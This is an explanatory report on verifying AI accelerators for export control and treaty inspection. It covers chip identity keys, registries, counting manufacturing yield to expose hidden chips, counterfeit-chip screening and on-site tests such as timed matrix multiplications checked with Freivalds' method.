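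Flashbots would combine a random number generator with a physical unclonable function, and suggests that the chip could create its key only after the operator receives the chip. Earlier handlers would then have no key to steal. This helps a user who distrusts the supply chain, but export controls have to guard against the user. A customer could create the key in software instead and send the chip elsewhere. To prevent this, an inspector would have to be present when the key is created, or the chip would need a factory key to authenticate the new one.

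It is hard to tell from short descriptions of Nvidia's chips which method the company uses. *Nvidia Hopper H100*, from Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, reports that the H100's key, like Blackwell's, is burned into fuses at production. That key could have been generated on the chip or outside it. Google's Titan security chip generates its own key after the tester assigns it a serial number, according to a blog post from the chip-design software company Cadence. The chip's identity is then stored in a secure database away from the factory.

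The type of key also determines who can safely read the registry. A registry of public keys contains nothing that helps anyone imitate a chip. The IRTF, a research body linked to the IETF, contrasts identities based on public keys with those based on a shared secret, such as the one in a phone's SIM card. If a registry held shared secrets, anyone who stole it could imitate every chip listed, so rival governments could hardly share one.

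*Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, describes three arrangements for signing the certificates. A company that makes chips for its own use signs the certificates itself, and a maker that sells on the open market signs them before shipping. A maker that builds chips to order can send the certificate requests to the customer, who signs them when the chips arrive. This last arrangement gives a cloud company control of its own hardware identities, but inspectors would be relying on certificates from the company they were inspecting. The maker could solve this by sending the registry its own list of public keys before shipment.

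### Counting what the factory made

An inspector can look for chips that the factory left out of the registry by comparing the counts at each stage of manufacture. This is difficult because many dies really do fail, and mainly the maker knows the yield, the share that works.

Suppose a foundry starts 10,000 wafers and loses 200 during processing. Each finished wafer has 60 dies, 70 percent of the dies pass the wafer test, and 95 percent of those survive packaging and the final test. A dishonest maker reports that only 67 percent passed the wafer test and enrols only the number of chips that this figure implies.

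| Stage | What happened | What the maker reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wafers finished | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Dies on finished wafers | 588,000 | 588,000 |
| Dies that pass the wafer test | 411,600 | 393,960 |
| Finished chips | 391,020 | 374,262 |
| Enrolled identities | 374,262 | 374,262 |
| Chips outside the registry | 16,758 | 0 |

The reported numbers match exactly, but the 16,758 missing chips would fill about 2,095 eight-GPU servers. Without certificates, the chips would fail attestation, but a buyer who never required attestation could still train models on them.

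An outsider would struggle to show that a claimed yield of 67 percent was false. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random, and the yield is *e*<sup>−*AD*</sup>, where *A* is the area of a die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. For a die of 8 square centimetres, 0.045 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 70 percent, and 0.05 gives 67 percent. On a wafer 300 millimetres across, those rates amount to about 32 and 35 defects. Designers also include spare sections that they can switch off, so a die with a defect may still be good enough to sell, and the choice of which dies to count as failures is partly commercial.

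The maker can spread the discrepancy across several figures. It can hide about 13,500 chips by understating three rates by one percentage point each, reporting 97 percent of wafers finished instead of 98, a yield of 69 percent instead of 70, and a packaging rate of 94 percent instead of 95.

Accounting for individual dies avoids the argument about yield. Because the identifier can encode a die's position on its wafer, the registry could require an outcome for all 588,000 positions: enrolled, failed at a particular test, or kept as a sample. The factory could support these records with the sheets of adhesive tape that hold the dies after sawing, since a machine picks off the good dies and normally leaves the failures behind. In the example, an average sheet would have 42 gaps where the maker's report allowed for 40. To hide the difference, the maker would have to put 17,640 dummy dies back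 in the gaps, and an inspector could test a random sample of the dies left on the tape.

Checking the tape would not reveal wafers that the foundry never declared. To find them, an inspector would need records of the blank wafers the foundry bought, its mask use, or the components that go into each package. In the example, 420 undeclared wafers would produce the same 16,758 chips. If each accelerator needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, those chips need about 100,500 stacks, which the memory suppliers should have recorded as sales. Some stacks break during assembly, so this comparison also has a margin of error.

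Totals can also match when two frauds cancel out. An insider who diverts 1,000 finished chips and enrols 1,000 keys that belong to no chip leaves the total unchanged. Inspectors therefore have to pick enrolled identities at random before shipment and ask the factory to show them the corresponding chips.

### Who keeps the registry

The chip maker is the obvious choice to keep the registry, because it already has the test results, signs the certificates and knows the first buyer. But it also has the best opportunity to leave chips out, and its government could order it to do so. A government registry could combine reports from several makers with customs records and penalize false reports, but foreign customers may not want another state to have a list of their hardware. An international body would be more acceptable to rival states, but it would need access to factories they consider strategic.

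If several parties run the registry together, a new entry could require signatures from the maker, the packaging firm and an inspector. No single signatory could then register a chip that does not exist, but there could still be chips that none of them knows about. A registry may also replace the maker's certificate. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* allows a chip to sign its own certificate if the verifier can check the public key against a trustworthy registry. Whoever edits that registry can decide which chips verifiers accept as genuine.

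Giving each factory its own signing key can limit the damage if one factory is dishonest. NVIDIA has separate issuing authorities for the sites that make its switch trays, so if someone at one site certified false identities, NVIDIA could revoke that site's authority alone. This would also invalidate the certificates of genuine trays from that site.

The keeper could also alter an entry years later, but an append-only log makes this visible. The keeper hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one value, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. The keeper can prove that a chip is in a log of 374,262 entries by supplying about 19 hashes, and can show with a similar short proof that today's log contains all of last month's. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose website certificates that an authority should not have issued.

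A dishonest keeper could still show one log to Washington and a different one to Beijing, so the parties have to compare roots with each other. Some in the chip industry favour a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of. SEMI already has a blockchain specification for tracing semiconductors, T25, and has scheduled a revision for its first round of ballots in 2026 (SEMI, 2025). Neither a log nor a blockchain can show that an entry was true when someone added it, or reveal a chip that nobody entered.

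Makers object to public records because they would expose business information. Even plain serial numbers reveal how much a company makes, and Allied statisticians in the Second World War used them to estimate German tank production. If a competitor sees ten chips from a sequentially numbered series and the highest number is 40,000, the usual estimate is that the maker has produced about 44,000. Identifiers that encode die positions reveal more, because they show which parts of the wafer fail.

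The log could hide the identifiers by publishing a hash of each one combined with a secret random value, which the maker reveals only to an inspector. Without the random value, a competitor could hash every possible identifier and look for matches, because identifiers follow a pattern. The number of entries would still show the production volume. Adding blank entries would hide the volume, but would also make the count that the inspector needs inaccurate. The best compromise is probably a public log with blank entries and a confidential audit to establish how many are real.

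### The NIST workshop of January 2026

Chip companies have their own reasons to want better records, mainly counterfeits and tampering. At a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in April 2025, they chose traceability as their top goal for both the short and the long term. NIST held a second workshop on 27 January 2026 and invited large buyers, including cloud companies, carmakers and government departments. NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* lists the programme.

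*Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) summarises its contributors' talks. Andersen, from Google, and Eilertson, from Microsoft, said that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do it alone, a problem similar to an inspector's. Leobandung, from IBM, described a way to detect malicious tampering from data collected during fabrication, without destroying the chip. Trehan, also from Microsoft, covered the difficulties and opportunities of seeing further into the supply chain. Schiffman, from HP, listed the areas where traceability would help a computer maker, including physical security, regulation and sourcing.

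Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026), in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, report that participants agreed the problem was too large for one company, but few wanted to replace their internal systems with a universal one. Participants were willing to adopt common standards and terms, but reluctant to expose proprietary data or redesign processes that give them an advantage. Packages that combine dies from several suppliers made the problem more urgent, because a buyer has to trust every contributor. Participants could not agree on who should pay, and Lightman and colleagues expect the cost to be passed on to consumers eventually.

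The working group of cloud and chip companies wanted to agree within six months on the minimum data that a record should contain, then test it in a trial that would also estimate the cost. The carmakers' group asked how anyone could verify data from foreign sources. The government group wanted regulations requiring supply-chain companies to identify themselves with standard codes, and said the government would have to show it was willing to enforce or reward adoption. As of May 2026, NIST planned to start a prototype within a couple of months, possibly covering only part of the supply chain, and to hold another workshop in spring 2027.

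Industry has proposed going further. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) reports a talk in which Prabhu Jayanna of AMD called for a permanent record of every major step from wafer to distribution. Digital signatures would connect the design files, the manufacturing data and the finished chip, and outside auditors would check the result. The audits matter more than the signatures against enrolment fraud, because a signature is still valid when a packaging manager signs a false statement that a die failed.

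Commercial traceability also starts from a chip that somebody has. A cloud company checking whether a delivered accelerator is genuine needs only the record for that accelerator. Export officials and treaty inspectors also need to learn of accelerators that nobody has shown them, so their registry has to be complete. Few ordinary customers would pay for that completeness.

### Proposals for an AI chip registry

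Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 have this second purpose. In April 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposed a registry of AI chips, chip factories and data centres. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the security processors, and each production line's output would go to randomly chosen testing sites. Customers would also receive random assortments of chips, so that an insider who compromised a batch could not direct it to a particular buyer.

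Inspectors would also examine about one finished device in 1,000 in detail. If an insider slipped in 1,000 compromised chips, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63 percent. For 100 chips it is under 10 percent, and for 3,000 it is 95 percent. These figures assume that the examination always recognises a bad chip, and they don't apply to chips that leave the factory before inspectors draw the sample. According to the proposal, a basic version of the system could grow fairly quickly, but very high assurance would take longer.

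Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a plan for stopping very large AI training runs that includes a global registry, monitoring of key materials, a chain of custody for chips and identity checks on buyers. They argue that credible mechanisms already exist, but acknowledge that some, particularly those that need hardware changes, are not ready to deploy. They don't assume that the political will exists.

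Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. A chip registry gets the second-highest rating, near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Analysing customs data for suspicious chip flows is rated currently deployable. Ansari considers a registry easier to enforce for advanced chips than for a widely produced commodity, because fewer than two dozen factories made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. That advantage will shrink if more countries build such factories.

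The rating seems fair for the database, which is ordinary technology, but it is much weaker evidence that the entries would be complete. Ansari reports that identifying chips by physical unclonable functions still needs research on security and feasibility, and none of the three proposals includes a trial in which insiders try to get chips past the registry. Such a trial would be fairly cheap to run at a single packaging plant, with the company's consent, and would be more informative than another estimate of readiness.

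### Chips already sold

A new registry would have to account for accelerators already sold. For Nvidia's Hopper and later generations, late enrolment can start from the key that Nvidia certified at manufacture. An inspector connects to the GPU, sends a challenge, and records the GPU's identity, its holder and the date. If the GPU later disappears, the registry will show that it is missing.

This doesn't show where the GPU was before or whether someone had already copied its key. A chip without a key needs an applied tag or an intrinsic fingerprint, and the reference reading is then taken from whatever chip the holder chose to present, which may already be a duplicate.

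Late enrolment also depends on holders enrolling the chips they have. Suppose a maker sold 100,000 accelerators two years ago and their holders now enrol 92,000. If 3 percent of accelerators fail each year, about 5,900 of the missing 8,000 have probably failed, which leaves about 2,100 unaccounted for. If 4 percent fail, only about 160 are unaccounted for. As with yield, whoever supplies the failure rate can hide smuggled chips by overstating it, unless holders have to present the failed ones.

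The maker's sales records would help more than a better estimate. If Nvidia recorded each GPU's identity and first buyer, officials could set an enrollment deadline and then ask each buyer about its unenrolled GPUs. Company-1 would have had to account for every GPU it had bought. But a buyer could reply that it had resold its missing GPUs, and officials would have to trace each one to its next owner, who may be in a country that doesn't take part.

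## Screening for counterfeit, remarked and recycled chips

An inspector who enrols a GPU years after its sale, like a company that buys from a reseller, may be given a worn-out chip or a cheaper model with a false label. Military buyers have struggled with this for years, because weapons often stay in service long after manufacturers stop making their chips, and the buyers then turn to the open market.

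### Five kinds of bad chip

GAO (2012), the audit office of the US Congress, describes counterfeiting as generally "the misrepresentation of parts' identity or pedigree". This covers both imitations and genuine chips with a false history. Toohey (2011), then president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, told the Senate that counterfeiters, mainly in China, used open fires, sanding and acid washes to turn electronic waste into chips they could sell. They then added new labels by digital printing or laser. The association says most counterfeits are relabelled chips of this sort, which look newer or better than they are.

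| Kind | What the buyer gets | What a check of the device identity key would show |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A genuine chip taken from used equipment and sold as new | Nothing wrong |
| Remarked | A genuine chip with the label of a better model, a higher grade or a later year | The real model, if the certificate or registry records it. A false year or grade could pass |
| Cloned | Another company's imitation | No valid certificate, unless the imitator has extracted a genuine key |
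| Overproduced | A chip from the right factory that the designer never ordered | No valid certificate, unless an insider enrolled it |
| Defective, sold as good | A genuine chip that failed a test | Nothing wrong, if the factory certified the chip before it failed |

A recycled chip passes authentication because it is the chip that the manufacturer certified. The key identifies the chip but doesn't show how long it has run in a server. A registry could fill this gap by recording when each GPU first answered a challenge and who held it then. If a reseller offered a "new" GPU that had first answered a challenge two years earlier for a cloud company, the buyer could see that it was used.

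Defective chips can also have valid keys. In *DNA marking of ICs still causing discontent* (McHale, 2015), Lee Mathiesen of the chip supplier Lansdale Semiconductor says that every manufacturer's scrap bins contain authentic products that fall short of the advertised quality. If the factory has already certified such a chip, it has to revoke the certificate as well as throw the chip away.

### How many turn up

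Nobody knows what share of the chips on the open market are counterfeit, because published figures count only the cases that someone noticed and disclosed. The best-known count comes from the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012), which reported 1,800 cases involving more than a million suspect parts, some of them in the Air Force's largest cargo plane. The inquiry covered purchases in 2009 and 2010, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012).

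Companies apparently never reported most of these cases to the Defense Department or the police, according to IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry*. Boeing reported a suspect part in a Navy surveillance plane only after the committee began asking questions, and L-3 Communications told the Air Force about a suspect memory chip the day before the committee's staff were due to meet Air Force officials.

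More recent figures come from ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics industry. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* gives a total of 748 parts for 2025, compared with ERAI's 768 in 2022 and 786 in 2023. The 2025 total was 29.1 percent below that of 2024, or 7.4 percent below if we exclude a batch of 248 parts that the US government added in 2024. A "part" apparently means a part number, so one entry could cover a single chip or thousands. About 69 percent of the 2025 entries were suspected counterfeits, and the rest were faulty in some other way.

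Independent distributors and test laboratories, which test chips as part of their business, supplied 80 percent of ERAI's 2025 reports. The original chipmakers supplied 4 percent, and companies that sell finished equipment less than 1 percent. A company that has already soldered a counterfeit into its product has good reason not to report it, even though ERAI doesn't publish the names of companies that report. Federal contractors also report to a government database, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, but only registered participants can use it, so outsiders can't easily compare its reports with ERAI's.

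Worldwide chip sales rose by more than 25 percent in 2025, but reports to ERAI didn't rise to match. Akhoundov suggests that much of the growth came from high-end AI components, which are harder to counterfeit. Another possible reason is that large AI companies usually buy from the maker or its partners and rarely send chips to the laboratories that report to ERAI. ERAI recorded a Supermicro part for the first time in 2025, but the report doesn't describe the part or what was wrong with it.

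Obsolete parts made up 60 percent of the 2025 entries, but 36 percent were still in production. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Public Comments* (2012) used ERAI's 2012 data and found that buyers could have got about 40 percent of the counterfeited parts from the manufacturer or an authorised distributor. The association's members would have made those sales, but buying from these sources is still sound advice, because a chip that comes straight from its maker has had few chances to be swapped.

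### An incoming inspection, step by step

A buyer who has to use the open market usually starts with cheap checks and does the destructive ones last. The costs and times below are rough estimates, since laboratories' prices vary with the chip and order size.

| Step | Rough time and cost | Does the chip survive? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | About an hour of staff time per order | Yes | Forged documents |
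| Markings | Minutes per chip | Yes | Careful copies |
| Package surface | Minutes under a microscope, longer with solvents | Usually, though solvents can spoil the finish | Used chips that nobody has resurfaced |
| X-ray | Minutes per chip, on a machine that may cost over $100,000 | Yes | Genuine chips with years of wear |
| Electrical test | Minutes with an existing test program, but weeks and tens of thousands of dollars to write one | Yes | Used or remarked chips that still work |
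| Opening a sample | Several hours, plus the price of the chip | No | Fakes among the chips left unopened |

The buyer first traces the documents back to the manufacturer and checks whether the quantities make sense. Omnetics, a maker of connectors, learned that distributors in China were offering more of its products than it had ever made. But genuine documents can belong to other chips. Dan Deisz of Rochester Electronics, a supplier of discontinued chips, told McHale that no standard defines what traceability paperwork must contain.

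Next, the inspector compares the logo, lettering and date code with those of a known genuine chip. Most large manufacturers also etch production codes on their chips that only they can interpret. The Semiconductor Industry Association says independent dealers are limited in their ability to detect counterfeits partly because they lack this information, so a buyer should send photographs to the manufacturer if it is willing to help.

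A counterfeiter who remarks a chip usually has to remove the old markings first. Sanding leaves fine parallel scratches. A new black coating may hide the scratches, but it may also fill in the small moulded dimples on the package. The inspector looks for scratches and shallow dimples under a microscope, then wipes a sample with solvent to see whether the coating or ink comes off.

X-rays show the size of the silicon die and the wires or solder balls that connect it to the package. The inspector can compare the image with one of a genuine chip, or compare chips in the same lot with one another. If half the lot has a larger die, somebody has mixed two products. An X-ray of an AI accelerator would show whether the processor and its memory stacks are present.

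An electrical test shows whether a chip works, not whether it is genuine. Of the suspected counterfeits that ERAI recorded in 2025, 24 percent had passed an electrical test and 12 percent had failed one. Most of the others presumably had no result on file, so two-thirds of those with a result had passed. That share may make the test look weaker than it is, because ERAI doesn't class a chip as a suspected counterfeit if its only known fault is electrical. But Akhoundov notes that companies often leave out the tests that a chip passed, so the share could also be too low.

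Finally, the laboratory dissolves the plastic of a few chips with acid and reads the markings on the silicon. This is strong evidence about those chips, but a dishonest seller can mix genuine and fake ones. If 5 percent of a large lot is fake, opening three chips has only a 14 percent chance of finding one, and a 95 percent chance requires opening 59. That would be very expensive with AI processors, which were worth up to about $42,000 each in the New Jersey case if each baseboard carried eight.

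A GPU's silicon also sits face down in its package, so removing the lid exposes only the blank back. Silicon lets some infrared light through, so a laboratory may be able to see the circuits without destroying the chip. Someone would have to test current accelerators to find out whether this works through the full thickness of the die.

### Standards and laboratories

The main standard for these tests is AS6171, from the engineering body SAE International. The University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026) included a course on that year's updates to the standard. Altium's *The Fight Against Counterfeit Components and How AI Can Help* recommends that buyers check independent distributors' inspections against a related standard, AS6081. Many independent dealers have also followed the inspection standards of their own trade group, the Independent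 Distributors of Electronics Association. The Semiconductor Industry Association considers those standards only partly effective, and notes that some dealers and laboratories admit that their success in detecting counterfeits depends on how poorly the counterfeits are made.

A standard specifies which tests a laboratory should run, but not how often the laboratory reaches the right answer. ERAI's figures don't measure this either, because they omit counterfeits that passed every test. Measuring it would require sending several laboratories a mixture of known genuine and known counterfeit chips without revealing which were which. No published trial of this kind seems to cover AI processors. The 2006 test of tamper-detection experts suggests that a laboratory's experience is a poor substitute for such a trial.

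### Fake graphics processors

Consumer graphics cards are the best-documented examples, because repair technicians publish what they find. Most of the known cases involve the RTX 4090, an expensive Nvidia gaming card. TweakTown's *There's a new GeForce RTX 4090 scam* describes a 4090 that reached the American shop Northwest Repair with the processor from a cheaper RTX 3080 Ti. The two processors are nearly the same size and fit the same contacts. Someone had polished the original label off the processor and etched a new one, and at least one memory chip held 256 megabytes instead of 2 gigabytes.

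In June 2025 a technician found that three of the four RTX 4090s he received for repair contained older chips. According to TechSpot's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes*, the forgers had etched the right model name but left the original QR codes, which sit in a different place on the older chips.

In 2026, Northwest Repair examined a better fake, which a customer had bought on eBay and which no test computer detected. Thubron's *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090 with laser-etched VRAM* reports that the technician found a short circuit in the memory's power supply and then, under a microscope, a solder pad that someone had cleaned. He then saw that the memory chips were missing their top layer and that the processor had new markings too. He admitted that he had missed the signs at first. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated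 fake with laser-etched VRAM* adds that the small components around the processor were laid out as on an older model, which he could see only by comparing the card with a genuine one.

Other forgers don't use a real processor. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* reports that a Chinese hardware dealer paid about $221 for a card with a plastic imitation glued to the board. The lettering was in the wrong font, and the date code implied that Nvidia made the chip in 2030. In Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project*, a Russian technician describes a dummy package soldered in place like a real one. Its colour, reflections and lettering were slightly off, and its contacts did not look like those of a working processor.

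These last two forgeries would have failed as soon as anyone switched them on, so the sellers offered the cards as broken or as repair projects. Company-1's alleged replicas also depended on nobody switching them on. Inspectors should therefore look more closely at any machine said to be out of order.

A chip that works can be harder to judge. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the buyer of two second-hand H100s had noticed that their device ID, a code that identifies the model to the computer, was wrong. The H100 comes as a card for a standard slot and as a module, called SXM5, that mounts on a baseboard. He had bought cards, but their ID was the module's. Each card also had a warranty sticker over one screw, and he did not think Nvidia's factory used such stickers.

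A reply explained how to run Nvidia's attestation and said that a pass would show, with some certainty, that the chip was a real H100. But it warned that attestation would still succeed if someone had taken the chip off a module and soldered it to a card. It is unclear from the thread whether this had happened. To detect such a swap, an inspector would need a registry of the type of board each processor left the factory on, and would have to compare that record with the board in the server.

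### Signs of use and ageing sensors

Used data-centre chips are common enough to make recycling a concern. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* cites industry reports of a surge in A100 and H100 chips that firms strip and rebuild into other systems. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that many of these GPUs in China have run nonstop for years. Selling used chips is not counterfeiting if the seller is honest about their history.

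Some signs of use are visible. A chip removed from a board may have uneven solder balls, traces of flux or a slightly warped package. A GPU may have thermal paste in the gaps around its components. One fake RTX 4090 had been ultrasonically washed, which suggests that a skilled refurbisher can clean off most of this.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also record how many memory errors they have had and how many memory rows they have stopped using. A GPU sold as new that has many recorded errors has plainly been used. A clean record is much weaker evidence that a GPU is new, because many used GPUs have had few errors and an administrator can reset some of the counts.

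Ageing sensors measure wear in a chip's transistors. The usual design puts two identical ring oscillators on the chip. These are loops of logic gates that switch on and off at a rate set by the speed of their transistors. One runs whenever the chip does, and the other runs only during measurements. Transistors slow down with use, so the first oscillator gradually becomes slower than the second. Comparing the two cancels out most of the effect of temperature and of differences between chips.

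Suppose both oscillators run at 500 megahertz when new, and after two years the busy one runs at 490, which is 2 percent slower. Manufacturing differences might leave a fresh pair up to 0.5 percent apart, so the sensor can easily detect that this chip has been used. The amount of use is harder to estimate because, in a common model, the slowdown grows with roughly the fifth root of time. The gap would be about 1.1 percent after one month and only 2.3 percent after four years. The transistors also recover a little when the power is off.

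The sensor has to be part of the chip's design. A refurbisher who controls the software that reports the measurement could replace the result, so the chip should sign the measurement, together with the inspector's nonce, using its identity key. For chips without a sensor, an inspector could compare the memory's start-up pattern with the reading taken at enrolment, since ageing changes that pattern too. A registry entry showing when the GPU first went into service would be simpler than either method.

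### The DNA marking mandate

In August 2012 the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the US military, announced that its suppliers would have to mark microchips with plant DNA for all new purchases after 15 November. Applied DNA Sciences, a company in New York State, made the material and gave each supplier a different DNA sequence, which the supplier could mix into its ink or apply invisibly. An inspector could check for the mark with a hand-held device, or swab it and send the sample to a laboratory that compared the sequence with a database.

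The Defense Logistics Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014) defends the choice of DNA marking with two trials, in which manufacturers marked about 14,000 and more than 350,000 parts. The laboratory identified every swab from a trial implementation. An independent laboratory tried to defeat the mark by chemical and mechanical means and failed. The agency doesn't describe these attacks in detail or mention any attempt to copy the DNA.

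One of the Semiconductor Industry Association's main objections was that the marks could be copied. It argued that a counterfeiter could imitate the material well enough to pass the hand-held check, and could pass the laboratory check by moving a mark to another chip or cloning its DNA. Cloning is at least plausible, because laboratories routinely multiply tiny samples of DNA. A supplier could change its DNA sequence often, but this would complicate the database and leave old material to dispose of.

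The chipmakers also objected that a mark shows who applied it, not whether the chip is genuine. If a broker marked old stock without detecting the counterfeits in it, the marks would make those counterfeits appear certified. Many manufacturers label chips with lasers instead of ink, and the association knew of no successful use of the DNA on such chips. It was also wary of relying on a single company with 27 employees, which had reported having enough money to operate until about November 2012.

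Cost was perhaps the most serious obstacle. AERI's *Distributors No Longer Responsible for DNA Marking of Electronic Components* (2014), written by a distributor, puts the cost of setting up to mark chips at over $50,000 per distributor. If 20 distributors had each paid that, it would have come to about $12 for each of the roughly 85,000 chips the agency expected to buy in a year. The agency agreed to reimburse suppliers for their annual licences. But the association estimated that military buyers made up less than 1 percent of the chip market, and that manufacturers sold only about 1 percent of that directly to the government, so a manufacturer could easily decide not to bother.

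That seems to be what happened. Deisz told McHale that the authorised suppliers withdrew, and that the agency went from buying 80 percent of these chips from them to buying 80 percent from brokers. He said that its costs doubled within six quarters. His company competes with those brokers, so his figures need independent confirmation. But the Defense Logistics Agency acknowledged part of the problem when it announced that it would take over the marking on 15 December 2014, saying that the old arrangement had added cost and delay.

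Since then the agency has marked the chips at its own test centre in Columbus, Ohio. The agency says that a swab can reveal the supplier, the part and lot numbers and the contract, but Mathiesen told McHale that every chip gets the same DNA mark wherever it came from, which would make tracing impossible. He also objected that staff have to take chips out of their packaging to mark them, which adds a risk of damage. Applied DNA Sciences told McHale that its technology helps trace parts but doesn't stop counterfeits. Neither the agency nor its critics say how many counterfeits the marks have exposed.

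In April 2026 the Defense Logistics Agency began looking for a replacement or an improvement. In *Microcircuit Traceability & Counterfeit Mitigation* (2026), it asks companies for new or alternative technologies that can trace an individual chip to its original vendor once it is out of its packaging. In 2012 the Semiconductor Industry Association had proposed chips that generate their own identifiers and authenticate themselves, which AI accelerators with certified keys can now do.

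## Checking on site that an AI chip is genuine

An inspector in a working data centre has to leave every chip usable, whereas a testing laboratory can destroy a few to identify them. The company that may have swapped some of the chips also controls the building, the power and the network. The inspector therefore needs to order the checks so that each one gives the company less opportunity to prepare for the next.

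Suppose a company has declared 10,000 AI accelerators at one site, eight in each of 1,250 servers, and a registry lists each accelerator's identity.

### The inspection in order

The inspectors announce the visit only a few hours ahead, which is too little time to build replicas or bring servers back from another country. From the announcement until the inspectors leave, no equipment may enter or leave the site, as in the buddy tag scheme. The company can't be trusted to enforce this freeze itself, so the agreement should require the inspectors' cameras to be installed at the gates beforehand.

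On arrival, the inspectors count the servers. They also open a few, because a chassis built for eight accelerators may hold four.

They then choose which accelerators to test, numbering them by their position in the building because the company's own inventory could leave machines out. The inspector and the company each write down a number from 1 to 10,000 and reveal them at the same time. If the inspector wrote 8,950 and the company wrote 6,214, they add the numbers, subtract 10,000 and test accelerator 5,164. Neither side can steer the result, so the company knows that the inspector isn't targeting a particular customer's machine. To choose several hundred accelerators, they can combine two much longer numbers and feed the result to an agreed program that lists the positions.

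Some of the accelerators chosen for inspection will be broken, or the company will say they are. If the company claims that 300 accelerators are broken, it could hide 100 decoys among them. A random sample of 294 would include about nine of the supposedly broken ones, of which about three would be decoys. The inspector should examine those nine by other means, such as an X-ray, and not accept working accelerators in their place.

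At each chosen server, the inspector reads the serial number and any applied tag. A company technician disconnects the server from the network and restarts it, and the inspector plugs in a trusted computer. This computer sends each accelerator a fresh nonce, checks the signed answer, and then sends a heavy calculation with a time limit. The calculation has to run in the same encrypted session as the challenge, or one chip could sign the answer while another ran the calculation. Finally, the inspector compares the identifiers with the registry.

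| Step | Decoy it catches | Decoy it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice | Replicas that the company hasn't finished | Decoys already in the racks |
| Freeze on movement | Genuine servers borrowed from another site after the announcement | A dummy that relays answers, since data can still move |
| Count | Empty racks and half-filled servers | Any replica of the right shape |
| Random choice | Dummies behind a show row of genuine machines | Dummies that the draw happens to leave out |
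| Serial or tag reading | A replica with the wrong number or without the enrolled tag | A copied number, or a genuine tagged chassis with the processors taken out |
| Power-on | An empty chassis or a plastic processor | A small computer that displays the right start-up messages |
| Fresh challenge over the inspector's link | A cheaper processor under a false name, or a recorded answer | A computer that holds an extracted key |
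| Timed workload | A computer that holds an extracted key, or a slower processor | A dummy with a fast hidden cable to a genuine accelerator |
| Registry comparison | Another genuine accelerator of the same model | A duplicate that someone enrolled in place of the original |

An auditor could direct some of these steps by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes such walkthroughs as cheaper than visits but easier to fake, for instance with AI-generated video. A remote auditor could still choose the servers at random but would not control the cable.

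### Making the chip do the work

A signature shows that someone can use the key, but a laptop with an extracted key could produce the same signature. A timed calculation tests whether the hardware using the key is as powerful as the declared chip.

Multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers) is a convenient calculation because AI accelerators are built for it. If each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns, the multiplication takes about 2*n*³ operations, or 250 trillion for *n* = 50,000. An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 67 trillion operations a second in single precision, so it needs at least 3.7 seconds. The older A100 can do at most 19.5 trillion, so it needs at least 12.8 seconds. With a six-second limit, an A100 labelled as an H100 would fail, while a genuine H100 could run well below its peak speed and still pass.

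The inspector can check the answer without an equally fast computer by using a shortcut that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the chip returns a product with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The inspector picks a random column of 0s and 1s, say (1, 1). Multiplying the second matrix by this column gives (11, 15), and multiplying the first matrix by that gives (41, 93). The chip's answer times the same column also gives (41, 93), so it passes. If the chip had returned 20 instead of 19, its answer times the column would have been (42, 93), and it would have failed.

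A check with one random column catches a wrong product at least half the time, so a wrong product has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 such checks. For the large matrices, each check takes 7.5 billion multiplications, compared with 125 trillion for the full product. Accelerators round their results, so the inspector has to allow small differences or use whole numbers.

A test of arithmetic speed can't distinguish an H100 from an H200, because the two have the same peak speed. They differ mainly in memory: the H100 has 80 gigabytes and the H200 has 141. The inspector could therefore load 120 gigabytes of random data, and only then reveal the order in which to compute a checksum over all of it. An H200 can read its memory at 4.8 terabytes a second, so it needs about 0.025 seconds. An H100 would have to keep 40 gigabytes in the server's main memory and fetch them over a link that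 carries about 64 gigabytes a second, which takes more than 0.6 seconds.

An H100 passed off as an H200 could also use memory from the accelerator next to it to pass the test. To prevent this, the inspector should test all eight accelerators at once. The test would need 960 gigabytes in total, and eight H100s have only 640.

A strict time limit would fail some genuine chips, just as a strict match threshold would fail some genuine particle tags. An accelerator slows down when it is hot or when the operator has capped its power. The inspector should set the limit from readings of chips known to be genuine, running under the power limits and temperatures of an ordinary data centre.

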